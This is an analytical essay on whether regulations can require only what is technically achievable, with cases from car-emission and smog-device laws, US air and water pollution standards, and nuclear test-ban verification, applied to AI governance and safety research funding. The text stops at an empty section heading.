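# Whether rules can require only what is technically achievable: the feasibility argument in technology and AI governance

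## The claim, and three things "feasible" can mean

The feasibility thesis is the claim that a standard can require only what is technically achievable when a government sets it. A standard is a rule that fixes how clean, safe or accurate something has to be, such as how much soot a car may emit per kilometre or how reliably a chatbot must refuse to help build a weapon. People have made versions of the claim about workplace safety, car exhausts, nuclear test bans and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In debates on artificial intelligence, those who make it usually also recommend that funders pay for technical safety research (work on methods for testing, monitoring and controlling AI systems) before regulators make up their minds. They reason that nobody can yet show that a very capable AI system is safe, so no regulator can sensibly demand that developers show it.

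People who hold the thesis may mean any of three things by it. The legal version, which is the boldest, is that a rule nobody can meet is not valid law, even if a parliament has passed it. The political version is a prediction that officials will not write such a rule, though they could. The enforcement version is that a rule will not hold if outsiders cannot check compliance, even if everyone bound by it can comply. These versions need different evidence. A single valid law that nobody could meet when it passed would refute the legal version, but a few such laws would not refute the political version, which is a claim about what usually happens.

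### Laws that demand the impossible

The best support for the legal version comes from *The Morality of Law* (1964, revised 1969), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law, including keeping rules secret, passing them after the fact, letting them contradict each other, and requiring the impossible. He held that a total failure in any of the eight leaves a country with something "not properly called a legal system at all". The reasoning is that law works by giving people rules to follow, and nobody can follow a rule that no conduct satisfies. Secret and retroactive laws have much the same defect, since people cannot follow a rule they had no way of knowing, so impossibility is arguably the root of most of the eight failures.

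Fuller also separated two moralities. The morality of duty sets the minimum conditions of living together, and the morality of aspiration concerns excellence, the fullest use of a person's powers. He thought law has to work with duty because it cannot compel anyone to be excellent. He pictured a scale from the most basic social obligations to the highest achievements, with a pointer marking where duty stops, and warned that setting the pointer too high may stifle experiment. On this scale, an emission limit that no factory has ever met seems to treat excellence as a duty. Fuller observed that a good teacher may ask more of pupils than they can give and then congratulate them on what they managed. But an official whose subjects fall short must either punish people who could not have done better or ignore the violation, and both damage the law.

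Double Aspect's *Protecting Consumers from the Rule of Law* (2025), a post on a Canadian law blog, argues from two recent Canadian cases that the problem arises in real legislation. It arises even in a kind of law that nearly everyone likes, which requires businesses to disclose information to consumers.

Fuller's argument applies poorly to factories, because an owner can obey a limit that no plant can meet by not running the plant. An emission limit applies only if the plant runs, whereas a person can't avoid a law against sneezing by choosing not to sneeze. Fuller accepted a similar burden when he allowed that people who enter a business with foreseeable risks may have to pay for the harm they cause by accident, since they can estimate that cost before they start. The same reasoning covers an owner who knows the limit before building. It is weaker for an owner whose plant already stands,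 and it fails for activities that nobody can stop, such as treating a city's sewage, where a limit that no plant can meet does demand the impossible.

California's courts have had to deal with the question. The state passed a law requiring gun makers to have semi-automatic weapons stamp identifying marks on ammunition as they fire, and the manufacturers protested that the technology was not good enough to comply. Their trade association sued, relying on a sentence in the state's Civil Code: "The law never requires impossibilities." As the libertarian magazine Reason (2018) reported, the California Supreme Court ruled that it could not invalidate the law on that ground. Smith & Wesson had announced in 2014 that it would pull some guns from the California market rather than comply, which is the closed plant in another form. A valid law that, on the industry's account, nobody could meet is awkward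 for the legal version. (Whether the industry's account was right is a separate matter.)

Philosophers disagree about the underlying premise that nobody can have a legal obligation to do what they are unable to do. The legal philosopher Wilmot-Smith rejects it, in part because he thinks a legal system that allows impossible obligations is a better one. Kahn replies in *Legal Obligation and Ability* that Wilmot-Smith's argument does not show such a system to be better, and that showing this would not refute the premise anyway. Ordinary law gives some support to Wilmot-Smith's view: a debtor with no money still owes the debt, and courts hold a clumsy driver to the standard of a competent one. But the feasibility thesis does not depend on settling this dispute. Even if Kahn is right, the premise requires only that people be able to comply in some way, and for most industrial activities, including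 training new AI models, they can comply by stopping.

### What officials will adopt, and what they can check

The remaining claims are about practice. Adam Gleave, co-founder and chief executive of the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, made a version of them in *Day 1 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025), a talk to policymakers and engineers at a conference in Washington. He observed that people frame AI policy as a choice between fast innovation and "onerous, really expensive regulation", and said he could see why, because "we're simply lacking effective technical mechanisms" for anything better. He compared this to acid rain, where banning every coal plant would have done great economic damage and doing nothing was bad for public health, but better measurement made a middle course possible. He cited pollution monitors on power plants and differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing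 statistics without exposing individuals, as techniques that had removed the dilemma, but conceded that not every problem has so clean a solution.

This claim is weaker than the political version of the thesis, because a regulator with two bad options can still pick the strict one. Concluding that officials will not act requires a further premise about political will, meaning the readiness of those who make and enforce rules to adopt one and accept its drawbacks. The premise is plausible. A ban immediately harms particular firms and workers, who know they are affected, while the people it protects are scattered and may never learn that it protected them. A working technique also removes the industry's best objection. But the premise describes only a tendency, and officials learn what is possible largely from the firms they regulate. Those firms have an obvious reason to understate it, so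 some of what they report as impossible will be possible but unwelcome to them.

Gleave named two checking mechanisms that he thought AI policy needed. The first would let outsiders test whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Much of the expertise is classified and held in US national laboratories, and the experts often cannot test a company's model because they would have to send secret material over the public internet. Gleave proposed running the model in a secure environment managed by a trusted third party, which protects the secret questions from exposure and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The second mechanism concerns American export controls on advanced AI chips, which now "run on paperwork and trust". Features built into the chips could report their location.

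Neither proposal requires a new discovery. Gleave called the testing problem "very solvable" and pointed out that several cloud providers already hold the relevant certifications. He described the chip features as an extension of security hardware that companies already use for commercial reasons. "Lacking" here seems to mean that nobody has assembled the parts, paid for the work or agreed to use the result. That is a real obstacle, but it is not technical impossibility, and by 2026 Gleave himself was complaining that existing tools go unused.

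The enforcement version rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a firm saves an amount c by breaking a rule, and faces a fine F if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability p. Breaking the rule is profitable whenever c is larger than p × F. If the breach saves 1 million dollars and the fine is 20 million, inspectors have to catch just over one offender in twenty to make it unprofitable. If they can catch nobody, no fine is large enough, and the firms that comply anyway bear a cost that their rivals avoid. The enforcement version is therefore strong where checking is close to impossible and compliance is expensive. It is much weaker where checking is merely patchy, because a heavy fine can make up for a low chance of detection (up to the point where the firm could not pay it). At the same conference, Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, listed tools for enforcing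 AI policy agreements among the things technologists could contribute, according to FAR.AI's own summary, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025).

In *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a late 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave described how such tools might become rules. A small team has an idea, a wider research field grows around it, and someone produces a rigorous proof of concept. For FAR.AI's own method of training models not to deceive, which seemed to work at small scale, this meant repeating the work on far larger openly available models while trying to build deceptive systems that would defeat it. If the method survives, AI developers adopt it. Governments become involved only after that, when someone tells them that the method is now industry best practice and belongs in their guidelines. If they wanted to regulate, they would ask for a method "at least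 as good as this" rather than prescribe the method itself.

On this path the government acts last, which works when a technique has almost no drawbacks. Gleave hopes for a trained model so plainly better than the original that there is no reason not to use it. Other techniques do have drawbacks. In the same interview, he expected that training models to be easier to interpret would somewhat reduce their performance. He also said that governments may have to mandate or nudge companies towards measures that help the field as a whole but are in no single company's interest. Companies are unlikely to adopt such measures on their own, so the measures would not become the best practice that officials are supposed to copy. When a safeguard has significant drawbacks for companies, then, this path seems to stop before the government acts.

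### From the thesis to a research budget

Someone can accept every version of the feasibility thesis and still reject the conclusion about funding, which needs further premises. One is that a missing technique, rather than a lack of political will, is holding up the rule. Another is that research money can produce the technique before the decision it is supposed to inform. Officials must also adopt the technique once it exists. Gleave complains that in the AI safety field, one organisation develops something, tries to pass the baton, and finds no one there to take it, so the effort fails after the research has succeeded.

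The premise most open to doubt is that public or charitable research money has to come first. If a rule with a deadline would push companies to do the research themselves, then money spent beforehand partly replaces theirs. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a literature review by a Washington think tank, lists twelve conditions that make firms more likely to respond to a rule by innovating. One is that technology policy complements regulation, which suggests using research support and rules at the same time.

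A reader can also reject the thesis and still want the research. Better tools make rules cheaper to obey and harder to evade, so they are worth funding even if governments could have acted without them.

### Able, checkable, affordable

Much of the confusion comes from the word "feasible", which can refer to three different questions. The first, compliance feasibility, is whether the people bound by a rule can follow it. The second, verification feasibility, is whether an outsider can tell if they have. A rule can easily have one without the other. Any driver can keep to a speed limit on an empty road at night, but hardly anyone can check. If a rule instead required keeping a river free of a chemical that seeps naturally out of the rock, a laboratory could detect every breach, but nobody could comply.

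Affordability is the remaining question, and lawmakers often combine it with the first. The US Clean Water Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set some limits at what factories could reach with the "best available technology economically achievable". "Achievable" here depends partly on money, because the agency has to consider cost, though Congress deliberately declined to require a precise comparison of costs and benefits, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy research group. When an industry tells a regulator that it cannot comply, it may be making a claim about technology, namely that no equipment exists. It may instead mean that the equipment is ruinously expensive, or that the oldest third of its factories would close while the rest carried on at a profit.

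### Four kinds of rule

How much the thesis matters depends on where a rule gets its limit. A technology-based standard bases its limit on what the best existing equipment or the best performers achieve. Lawyers often call this the "state of the art", the most advanced practice available at a given time. A technology-based standard is easy to confuse with a rule that names the equipment. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, uses "technology standard" for a rule that mandates a particular method, such as a specific way of capturing a power plant's carbon dioxide, and "performance standard" for one that fixes a result, such as grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. A technology-based standard can take either form. Gleave's path ends in a technology-based standard, since "at least as good as this" is a performance limit that officials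 take from the best current practice. Such a rule automatically satisfies the feasibility thesis. It can also require more than the harm justifies, because a factory must install the controls even where its discharge would not have harmed the river.

A harm-based standard starts from the damage to avoid, regardless of what equipment exists. American water law used this approach before 1972, when officials decided how clean a river should be and derived each polluter's limit from that. *Technology-based standards*, a legal textbook chapter by Miller, Powers and colleagues, lists the difficulty of setting those limits among the reasons the approach failed. The limits were hard to set because officials didn't know how to divide responsibility for a dirty river among its polluters, not because filters were missing.

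A technology-forcing standard sets a limit that no available technology meets and a date by which firms must meet it. The IPCC's example is a refrigerator efficiency requirement slightly beyond the present-day level. Nicholas Ashford, who has modelled how firms respond to regulation, describes rules as technology-forcing "to different degrees", and lists stringency and the time allowed for compliance among the features that shape the response. A rule that requires ten times the performance of the best machine on sale within three years tests the claim that rules can require only what is achievable, but a rule that requires 2 percent more hardly tests it.

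The last kind is a conditional prohibition, a ban on an activity that lasts until someone demonstrates a stated capability. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until trials have shown that it works and is acceptably safe. An AI equivalent would forbid companies to train models above a certain size until they could show that they were able to control them. Companies can always comply with such a rule by refraining from the activity, unless it is one that nobody can do without. If the required technique is not developed in time, a technology-forcing standard leaves the government to decide what to do about an industry full of offenders, whereas a conditional prohibition just stays in force. The political objection remains, because a ban of unknown length is about the hardest measure for a regulator to get accepted.

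### A filter that removes 80 percent

Suppose each plant in an industry produces 100 kilograms of a pollutant a day. The best filter on sale removes 80 percent, so a well-run plant emits 20 kilograms. Biologists conclude that the surrounding valley can tolerate 5 kilograms a day from each plant, and the government orders 95 percent removal within four years. A plant that already uses the best filter must therefore cut its emissions by three quarters, from 20 kilograms a day to 5. The government based the 95 percent figure on the harm, and the rule is technology-forcing because no filter on sale can meet it. A technology-based standard would have required only 80 percent.

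| Outcome | What happens | Bearing on the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Plants have a 95 percent filter within four years | Counts against the legal and political versions |
| Closure | Plants that cannot comply stop running | Counts against the legal version, and against the political version if the government lets the closures stand |
| Delay | The government moves the deadline | Supports the political version, unless the filter arrives by the new date |
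| Waiver | The government excuses some or all of the plants | Supports the political version |
| Evasion | Plants report 95 percent and go on emitting 20 kilograms | Supports the enforcement version, if inspectors had no means of knowing |

An invention can be as simple as using two existing devices together. If a second filter behind the first also caught 80 percent of whatever reached it, the pair would remove 96 percent, and the industry would have complied with equipment already on sale. Real filters may well do worse on the small amount that reaches the second one. Still, the fact that the best filter removes 80 percent does not establish that nobody can remove 95 percent, because buying a second filter may be enough.

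The form of the rule matters too. If the government had written "5 kilograms a day" instead of "95 percent removal", a plant could comply with the old filter by running at a quarter of its capacity, or by switching to a raw material that gives off 25 kilograms where the old one gave off 100. Neither change would help the plant comply with the percentage rule.

Evasion is the easiest outcome to misread. Suppose the instrument in the chimney can be wrong by 10 kilograms either way. A reading of 12 could then come from a plant that emits 5 or one that emits 20, so an inspector cannot tell a compliant plant from one that has changed nothing. Cheating under these conditions supports the enforcement version of the claim. If the instrument is accurate but the ministry never sent anyone to read it, the same cheating is evidence only that the ministry failed to enforce the rule.

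Most of the conditions on ITIF's list concern the government and the market. Only one, that there should be many promising ways to comply, concerns the state of the technology. Firms are more likely to innovate if they find the threat of enforcement credible, expect the rules to tighten, and think higher authorities are unlikely to make the regulator back down. These beliefs about officials can be self-fulfilling. A plant owner who is sure that the government will postpone the deadline has little reason to pay for a better filter. Four years later there is no better filter, and the government postpones the deadline. This outcome is as consistent with a 95 percent filter that was achievable but that nobody had reason to build as it is with a rule that required too much.

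To place a real case in that table, we need to know what the rule demanded, what was technically possible on the day it was adopted, and whether the rule or the technique came first. The second is usually the hardest to establish. If a filter removed 95 percent once, on a laboratory bench, at forty times the price of the ordinary one, the ministry can say that such a filter exists and the industry can deny it.

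## Rules tied to existing equipment, 1949 to 1990

Legislators have built the feasibility thesis into some laws by making the duty depend on what people can already do. British workplace safety law has long worked this way. The English Court of Appeal settled the meaning of its central phrase, "reasonably practicable", in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of such roads secure, but excused an owner who could show that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable. The Coal Board argued that shoring up every road in its mines would cost too much.

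Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and escapes liability only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board had not shown this for the road where the miner died, so it lost.

A test like this never requires the impossible, but the owner carries the burden of proof and can't refuse a precaution merely because it is expensive. The case required no new technique, since miners had propped up roofs for centuries. For newer techniques, the date of discovery matters. In *Adsett v K and L Steelfounders* (1953), a case about a foundry worker made ill by dust, the same court judged the employer's precautions by what experts knew at the time.

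An employer is therefore not at fault for lacking a device that nobody has thought of. Once someone invents a cheap one, every foundry must have it, without Parliament passing another law. This is an advantage, and Parliament built the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 around the same phrase. The drawback is that a discovery imposes costs on those who must then use it. A single foundry can do little to prevent a discovery, since any competitor or supplier might make it, but a few large companies that build most of a country's cars are better placed to do so.

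### California waits for two devices

In October 1953 Kenneth Hahn, an elected supervisor of Los Angeles County, asked the county's lawyer whether it could require smog-control devices on new cars. The lawyer replied that such a requirement would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" as long as nobody was selling a device that worked properly. This was the legal version of the feasibility thesis. Hahn therefore spent years writing to carmakers to ask when a device would exist. *Before the Muskie Act*, a detailed history on the car-enthusiast website Ate Up With Motor, covers the correspondence and the resulting laws.

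In 1959 California's legislature told the state health department to set exhaust limits that would protect public health. The department chose 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide, which meant cutting an average uncontrolled car's hydrocarbon emissions by 80 percent and its carbon monoxide emissions by 60 percent. A 1960 law made enforcement of these harm-based limits depend on available equipment. It created a Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board to test devices and required carmakers to comply one year after the board had approved at least two, but it did not require anyone to invent one.

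It is hard to say what was technically possible in 1960. The engineer Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust by passing it over a surface that speeds up chemical reactions. But it could not work with leaded petrol, and nobody had tested it in freezing cold or great heat, as the law professor Ann Carlson recounts in Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026). General Motors told Hahn in 1959 that programmes to develop Houdry's device "now appear feasible". Ford had its own converter but dropped it in 1960 because it did not reduce carbon monoxide.

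By March 1962 Chrysler's engineers had determined that they could meet California's limits without a converter, by using a leaner fuel mixture and changing the ignition timing. This "Cleaner Air Package" was fairly cheap, though it needed more frequent and more careful tune-ups. That month, GM and Ford engineers reported progress on pumps that blew fresh air into the hot exhaust to burn off the pollutants. Yet in July GM's president answered a complaint from Hahn by pointing out that the state board had found no exhaust device it could approve. Chrysler did not submit its package to the board until October 1963.

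### The carmakers' agreement

In 1955 the American carmakers agreed, through the Automobile Manufacturers Association, to share emission-control technology royalty-free. In 1958 the association's engineering committee endorsed "a single announcement and uniform adoption date" for any device, so that no company could win publicity by going first. Chrysler strained this arrangement by lending prototypes to Los Angeles County in 1962, and the committee then met to discuss "the problems that had arisen". In early 1964 county officials said they would buy Chryslers for their fleet of 4,000 vehicles only if the cars had its emission-control package. Ford's president complained that "Chrysler is playing us as suckers", and Ford began fitting controls to some cars it sold to the county.

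The companies also offered technology they already had in order to delay rules requiring technology they did not want to fit. In November 1959, days before the health department announced its exhaust limits, they promised to install crankcase ventilation on new California cars. The system, which feeds fumes that leak past the pistons back into the engine, cost about 10 dollars a car and was already used on some taxis and trucks. A research director at American Motors admitted in a memo that the timing was meant to "possibly slow down any regulatory action". The promise brought a real improvement, but it was voluntary, and a company could withdraw it. After the industry extended the promise nationwide, Ford installed the system, then removed it during the 1964 model year from most of its cars in states that did not require it.

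By January 1964 the association knew the board would probably approve two exhaust devices soon. Its engineering committee resolved that members should aim to delay compliance until the 1967 model year. In March the committee's secretary suggested saying, if the board approved two catalytic converters, that there was "not enough engineering time" to fit them to 1966 models. On 17 June the board approved four devices from outside suppliers, three of them converters and one an afterburner. (Three were for factory fitting on 1966 models and one was for cars from 1962 onwards, according to the index to General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), a collection of documents that the carmakers gave the Supreme Court.) The approvals started the one-year period for compliance. In August the four largest American carmakers announced that they would equip most of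 their 1966 California cars after all. They used their own systems instead of the outside devices.

Two months is too short to invent an exhaust system, so the carmakers must have been able to comply, or nearly so, before the board required it. They disclosed this only after the approvals changed their obligations. Still, the documents from 1964 show a plan to delay by only one model year, and the excuse about engineering time may have been true of catalytic converters, which none of them fitted. The years from 1962 to 1964 matter more, but the evidence of deliberate delay in that period is less direct.

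The carmakers' doubts about the technology also had some basis. When the board tested 532 cars from the 1966 model year, more than half exceeded at least one of the limits, and cars with higher mileage did worse. The cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, another ingredient of smog, had gone up. Carmakers blamed poor maintenance. A device that passes a certification test may still be unreliable in everyday use, so when a law requires controls only once "workable" equipment exists, officials must decide whether passing the test is enough.

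### The antitrust suit

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in pollution-control equipment. Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy* reported that the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on such devices. The department alleged that they had instead cooperated to hold the devices back, from as early as 1953.

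The case never went to trial. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, and after eight months of negotiation the two sides agreed on a consent decree, a court order that ends a case without a finding of guilt. The companies admitted nothing, but the decree barred them from sharing confidential emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), a legal publisher's summary of a later dispute. Many states and cities wanted a trial, partly because a verdict would have helped them claim damages. The judge replied in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (Curtis, 1970) that the government's theory was "novel and unadjudicated" and that the government might well lose. The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed his decision. Twenty-two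 states and other plaintiffs sued anyway, and an appeals court dismissed their antitrust suits, as ELR's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) records. No court ruled on whether the companies had deliberately delayed, so the evidence that they did comes from their own memos and their actions in the summer of 1964.

### What proof costs a carmaker and earns a supplier

A company could have good reason not to disclose a working device even without colluding with its competitors. Suppose that four carmakers each sell a million cars a year in a state with a law like California's, except that approval of one device is enough to make such devices mandatory after a set period. The device costs a carmaker 50 dollars per car. Buyers will not pay extra for it, because the cleaner air benefits the whole city and the owner gets only a tiny share of that benefit. A carmaker that proves the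 device works must then fit it to a million cars a year, at a cost of 50 million dollars a year that it would avoid by proving nothing.

Now suppose an outside supplier shows that the same device works. It charges the carmakers 50 dollars for each one, spends 40 making it, and sells four million a year, for a profit of 40 million dollars. The same test result would cost each carmaker 50 million dollars a year and earn the supplier 40 million. Even if all four carmakers add 30 dollars to the price of a car and lose no sales, each still loses 20 million dollars a year.

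A patent could reverse this. If the carmaker that proves the device can charge its three competitors a royalty of 20 dollars per car, it receives 60 million dollars a year, which more than covers its own 50 million. It would also gain if a large customer, such as a county with 4,000 vehicles, preferred its cars. The real carmakers' agreements removed both rewards, because free licensing ruled out royalties and a common announcement date kept any one company from winning publicity. Before a law applies, such sharing can remove the reason to develop anything. Sharing does usually help technology spread, and it did so here once the limits were in force. In 1967 American Motors switched from air pumps to Chrysler's cheaper package without paying for it.

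California's requirement for two devices protected carmakers and buyers from a monopoly supplier. It also made outside suppliers' investments riskier, because one supplier's successful test had no effect until someone else's device passed too. The four suppliers that succeeded in 1964 sold nothing to the carmakers for their new cars. In 1967 the state health department reported that the industry's rejection of outside technology had "removed much of the stimulus" for carmakers to develop devices further. A rule triggered by outsiders' devices may work only once, if outsiders learn that proving a device does not lead to sales.

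The legislature nevertheless used a trigger again in 1971, for devices to reduce nitrogen oxides from cars of the 1966 to 1970 model years. The law, which General Motors and the other defendants reprinted, now needed only one accredited device. Once the state had accredited it and found that it was available, owners had to fit one. If there was only one manufacturer, it had to license the device or accept a price set by the state, and no device could cost more than $35 installed. Because car owners would pay, carmakers had less reason to hide what was possible, but the price cap reduced what a supplier could earn. The legislature declared that it was "now technically feasible to produce" such devices, but also that passing the law at once would give manufacturers more time to develop them.

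### German diesel cars

A fixed limit applies whether or not anyone has proved a device that meets it, but companies may still prefer not to show how much they can achieve. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, decided that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group's VW, Audi and Porsche had colluded between 2009 and 2014 over how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust. The cars injected a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Using more of the solution can clean the exhaust better, but drivers then need a larger tank or more refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and exchanged estimates of how much solution a car would use. Each could then be confident that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required.

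The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about 875 million euros in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Unlike the American carmakers in 1969, the companies acknowledged their part in the cartel. The Commission found that they already had the technology to do better than the legal limits required and had avoided competing to use it fully.

Cleaning its exhaust better would not have triggered a legal duty for any German carmaker, so the companies were avoiding commercial pressure. A competitor's cleaner car might have forced the others to match it. It might also have helped regulators justify a stricter limit later, although the Commission's case did not depend on that. The European limits guaranteed a minimum level of exhaust cleaning during the collusion, whereas California's exhaust limits had applied to nobody until the board approved its devices.

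### A health rule that produced seven standards

The evidence so far suggests that tying rules to existing equipment is a mistake, but the US Clean Air Act of 1970 provides the strongest evidence for doing so. The Act, which also set car emission limits that no available technology could meet, had a section on hazardous air pollutants, substances that can cause death or serious illness. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to list these pollutants and, within about a year of listing each one, limit what factories emitted so as to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". The section did not mention cost or technology.

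Many of these substances cause cancer, and scientists could not identify a dose that was certainly harmless. The safe limit then seems to be zero, which a factory can usually reach only by closing. Giovinazzo, in *Defending Overstatement*, describes the same difficulty in the act's general air quality standards, where reducing some common pollutants to zero would mean stopping all driving and shutting every power plant. Listing a carcinogen set a deadline for a standard that appeared to require closing an industry, so officials had a strong reason not to list it. By 1990 the EPA had listed eight substances and set standards for seven: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, arsenic and radioactive materials.

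This supports the political version of the thesis, although Congress did adopt the rule and it was the agency that balked at applying it. The statute may also have been more workable than the EPA feared. In 1976 the agency based its limit for vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, on what the best equipment could achieve. A federal appeals court rejected that method in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987). It held that the agency must first decide what level of risk is acceptable, without considering cost or feasibility, and could then consider both in choosing the extra margin of safety. It added that "safe" does not mean free of all risk. The EPA applied this approach to benzene in 1989. The agency could have read the law this way from the start, but by 1989 Congress was close to replacing the rule.

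The act's general air quality standards also ignored cost, but they fared better than the hazardous pollutant rule. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that approach in 2001. Giovinazzo points out that these standards work in two stages. The EPA first sets a target for air quality based only on health, and then the agency and the states decide how to meet it, and at that stage they may consider cost. He argues that Congress deliberately demanded too much so that officials could not use cost or uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing, though he accepts that they repeatedly missed the targets. The hazardous pollutant rule applied the health limit directly to each factory, with no later stage for planning gradual reductions. That difference suggests that harm-based limits are easier to sustain as regional goals than as immediate conditions for running a plant.

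Considering feasibility early did not guarantee speed either. Under the federal Air Quality Act of 1967, officials had to publish two documents for each pollutant, one on its harm and one on the feasibility, cost and effectiveness of controls, and the states then set standards. Greco (1971) reports in *The Clean Air Amendments of 1970* that only ten states had approved standards by July 1970, and that no state had an approved plan for meeting them by late September. Critics blamed cumbersome procedures, too little money and too few trained staff, problems that would slow any kind of rule.

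### The best 12 percent

Congress had already tried another approach in the Clean Water Act of 1972, which set limits in tiers that depended on equipment. By 1977 factories had to match the "best practicable control technology currently available", which the EPA generally took from the average of the best existing plants. By 1983, a deadline Congress later extended to 1989, they had to reach the stricter level of the "best available technology economically achievable". The EPA could base this tier on the single best plant in an industry, a pilot plant, or equipment from a different industry. "Available" technology could therefore be something that no factory in the industry was using yet. New factories had to meet a standard based on the best demonstrated technology as soon as they began operating.

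In 1990 Congress adopted a similar method for hazardous air pollutants. It named 189 of them in the statute, so the EPA no longer had to decide whether to list each one. It also gave the agency ten years to write standards for every industry that emitted them in large amounts. In an industry with at least 30 plants, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. In smaller industries, the average covers the best five plants. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant.

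Suppose an industry has 50 plants, so the cleanest 12 percent are six plants. If those six emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 kilograms of a pollutant per tonne of product, their average is 5, and 5 becomes the loosest limit the EPA may set. (In practice the agency allows for variation in a plant's emissions over time.) Four plants already comply. The other 46 have to improve, including two of the six used to calculate the average, and a plant that emits 60 kilograms per tonne must cut its emissions by more than 90 percent. A new plant would have to reach 2. The EPA can set a stricter limit than 5 if the cost is reasonable, but it cannot set a looser one because the cost is high.

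Under the new method, the EPA had issued standards for 174 categories of industry by 2004, about four years late, and it estimated that they would prevent more than 1.5 million tons of hazardous emissions a year. Under the old method, it had regulated only seven substances in twenty years. The difference supports the view that regulators act more readily when they can point to a plant that already complies. But at the same time, Congress also chose the pollutants, set a schedule, and provided for limits plant by plant if the EPA fell too far behind. Some of the improvement must come from those changes, though nobody can say how much.

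The averaging method also changes the incentive that caused trouble in California. The owner of the plant that emits 2 kilograms has reason to share its figures with the EPA, because the plant already complies and a strict limit imposes costs on competitors. An owner with one clean plant and nine dirty ones has reason to withhold the clean plant's figures, because they help set the limit for the other nine. The calculation covers only plants for which the EPA has emissions data, but the agency can order companies to supply it, so concealment is harder than it was for a carmaker with an untested device.

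Regulators cannot use this method to find out whether an industry could do much better than its best plants. If every plant uses poor equipment, the average of the best six will also be poor. Congress partly addressed this by requiring the EPA to review each standard every eight years for developments in technology. It also brought back the health test as a second step. Within eight years of setting a standard, the agency must check what risk remains and tighten the limit if the public still lacks an ample margin of safety.

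## Arms treaties and the means of checking them, 1958 to 1999

Nobody can order a nuclear power to hand over information the way the EPA can order a company to hand over its emission figures. A government that signs an arms treaty has to rely on what it can observe from outside or what the other side agrees to show it. Arms control is therefore a good test of the enforcement version of the thesis, that a rule will not hold if outsiders cannot check compliance. It is hardly in doubt that countries can comply, since any country can obey a nuclear test ban by not testing bombs. The test ban is also relevant because advocates of policy-directed AI safety research cite it as a precedent.

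By 1958 radioactive fallout had put the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain under pressure to stop testing. President Eisenhower wanted experts to study first whether anyone could monitor a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, initially refused, on the grounds that a test ban was a political matter and not a scientific one, but he gave way and the experts met in Geneva that July. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, reconstruct the technical arguments that followed. (CTBT stands for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.)

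The experts soon agreed that they could detect explosions in the air and the sea. Deep underground explosions were harder to detect, because distant observers could only measure the shaking of the ground. The experts had data from just one, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada called Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.) The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, announced that no station more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away had detected Rainier. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska, though that recording contained many other signals of similar size.

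The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to a kiloton or more would take about 650. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts with about ten seismographs each, and expected them to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to at least 5 kilotons. Inspectors would then have between 20 unidentified events a year to visit, by the Soviet estimate, and 100, by the American one. Both sides recommended a network based on Penney's plan, but the Western delegations wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, and the Soviets wanted a veto.

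### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so its fastest wave, the P-wave, should first move the ground up at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground first moves down at some stations. The method turned out to be very unreliable because the ground is never quite still, and a P-wave often emerges from the background so gradually that nobody can tell which way it started.

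In the early 1960s seismologists found a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes, by comparing P-waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along its surface. An explosion is compact and sudden, and generates weak surface waves. An earthquake with equally strong P-waves generates much stronger surface waves, more than six times as strong on average in measurements from Nevada.

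Location also helps to tell earthquakes from explosions. Nobody can bury a bomb 30 kilometres down, so any event deeper than that must be an earthquake. In one survey of events of magnitude 4.5 or more, depth or a position well out to sea identified 90 percent as earthquakes, and comparing the waves identified the rest. However, the wave comparison came too late for the negotiators. One of the main studies behind it, which compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions, appeared in June 1963, a month before they gave up on a full test ban.

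### What magnitude 4.75 meant in kilotons

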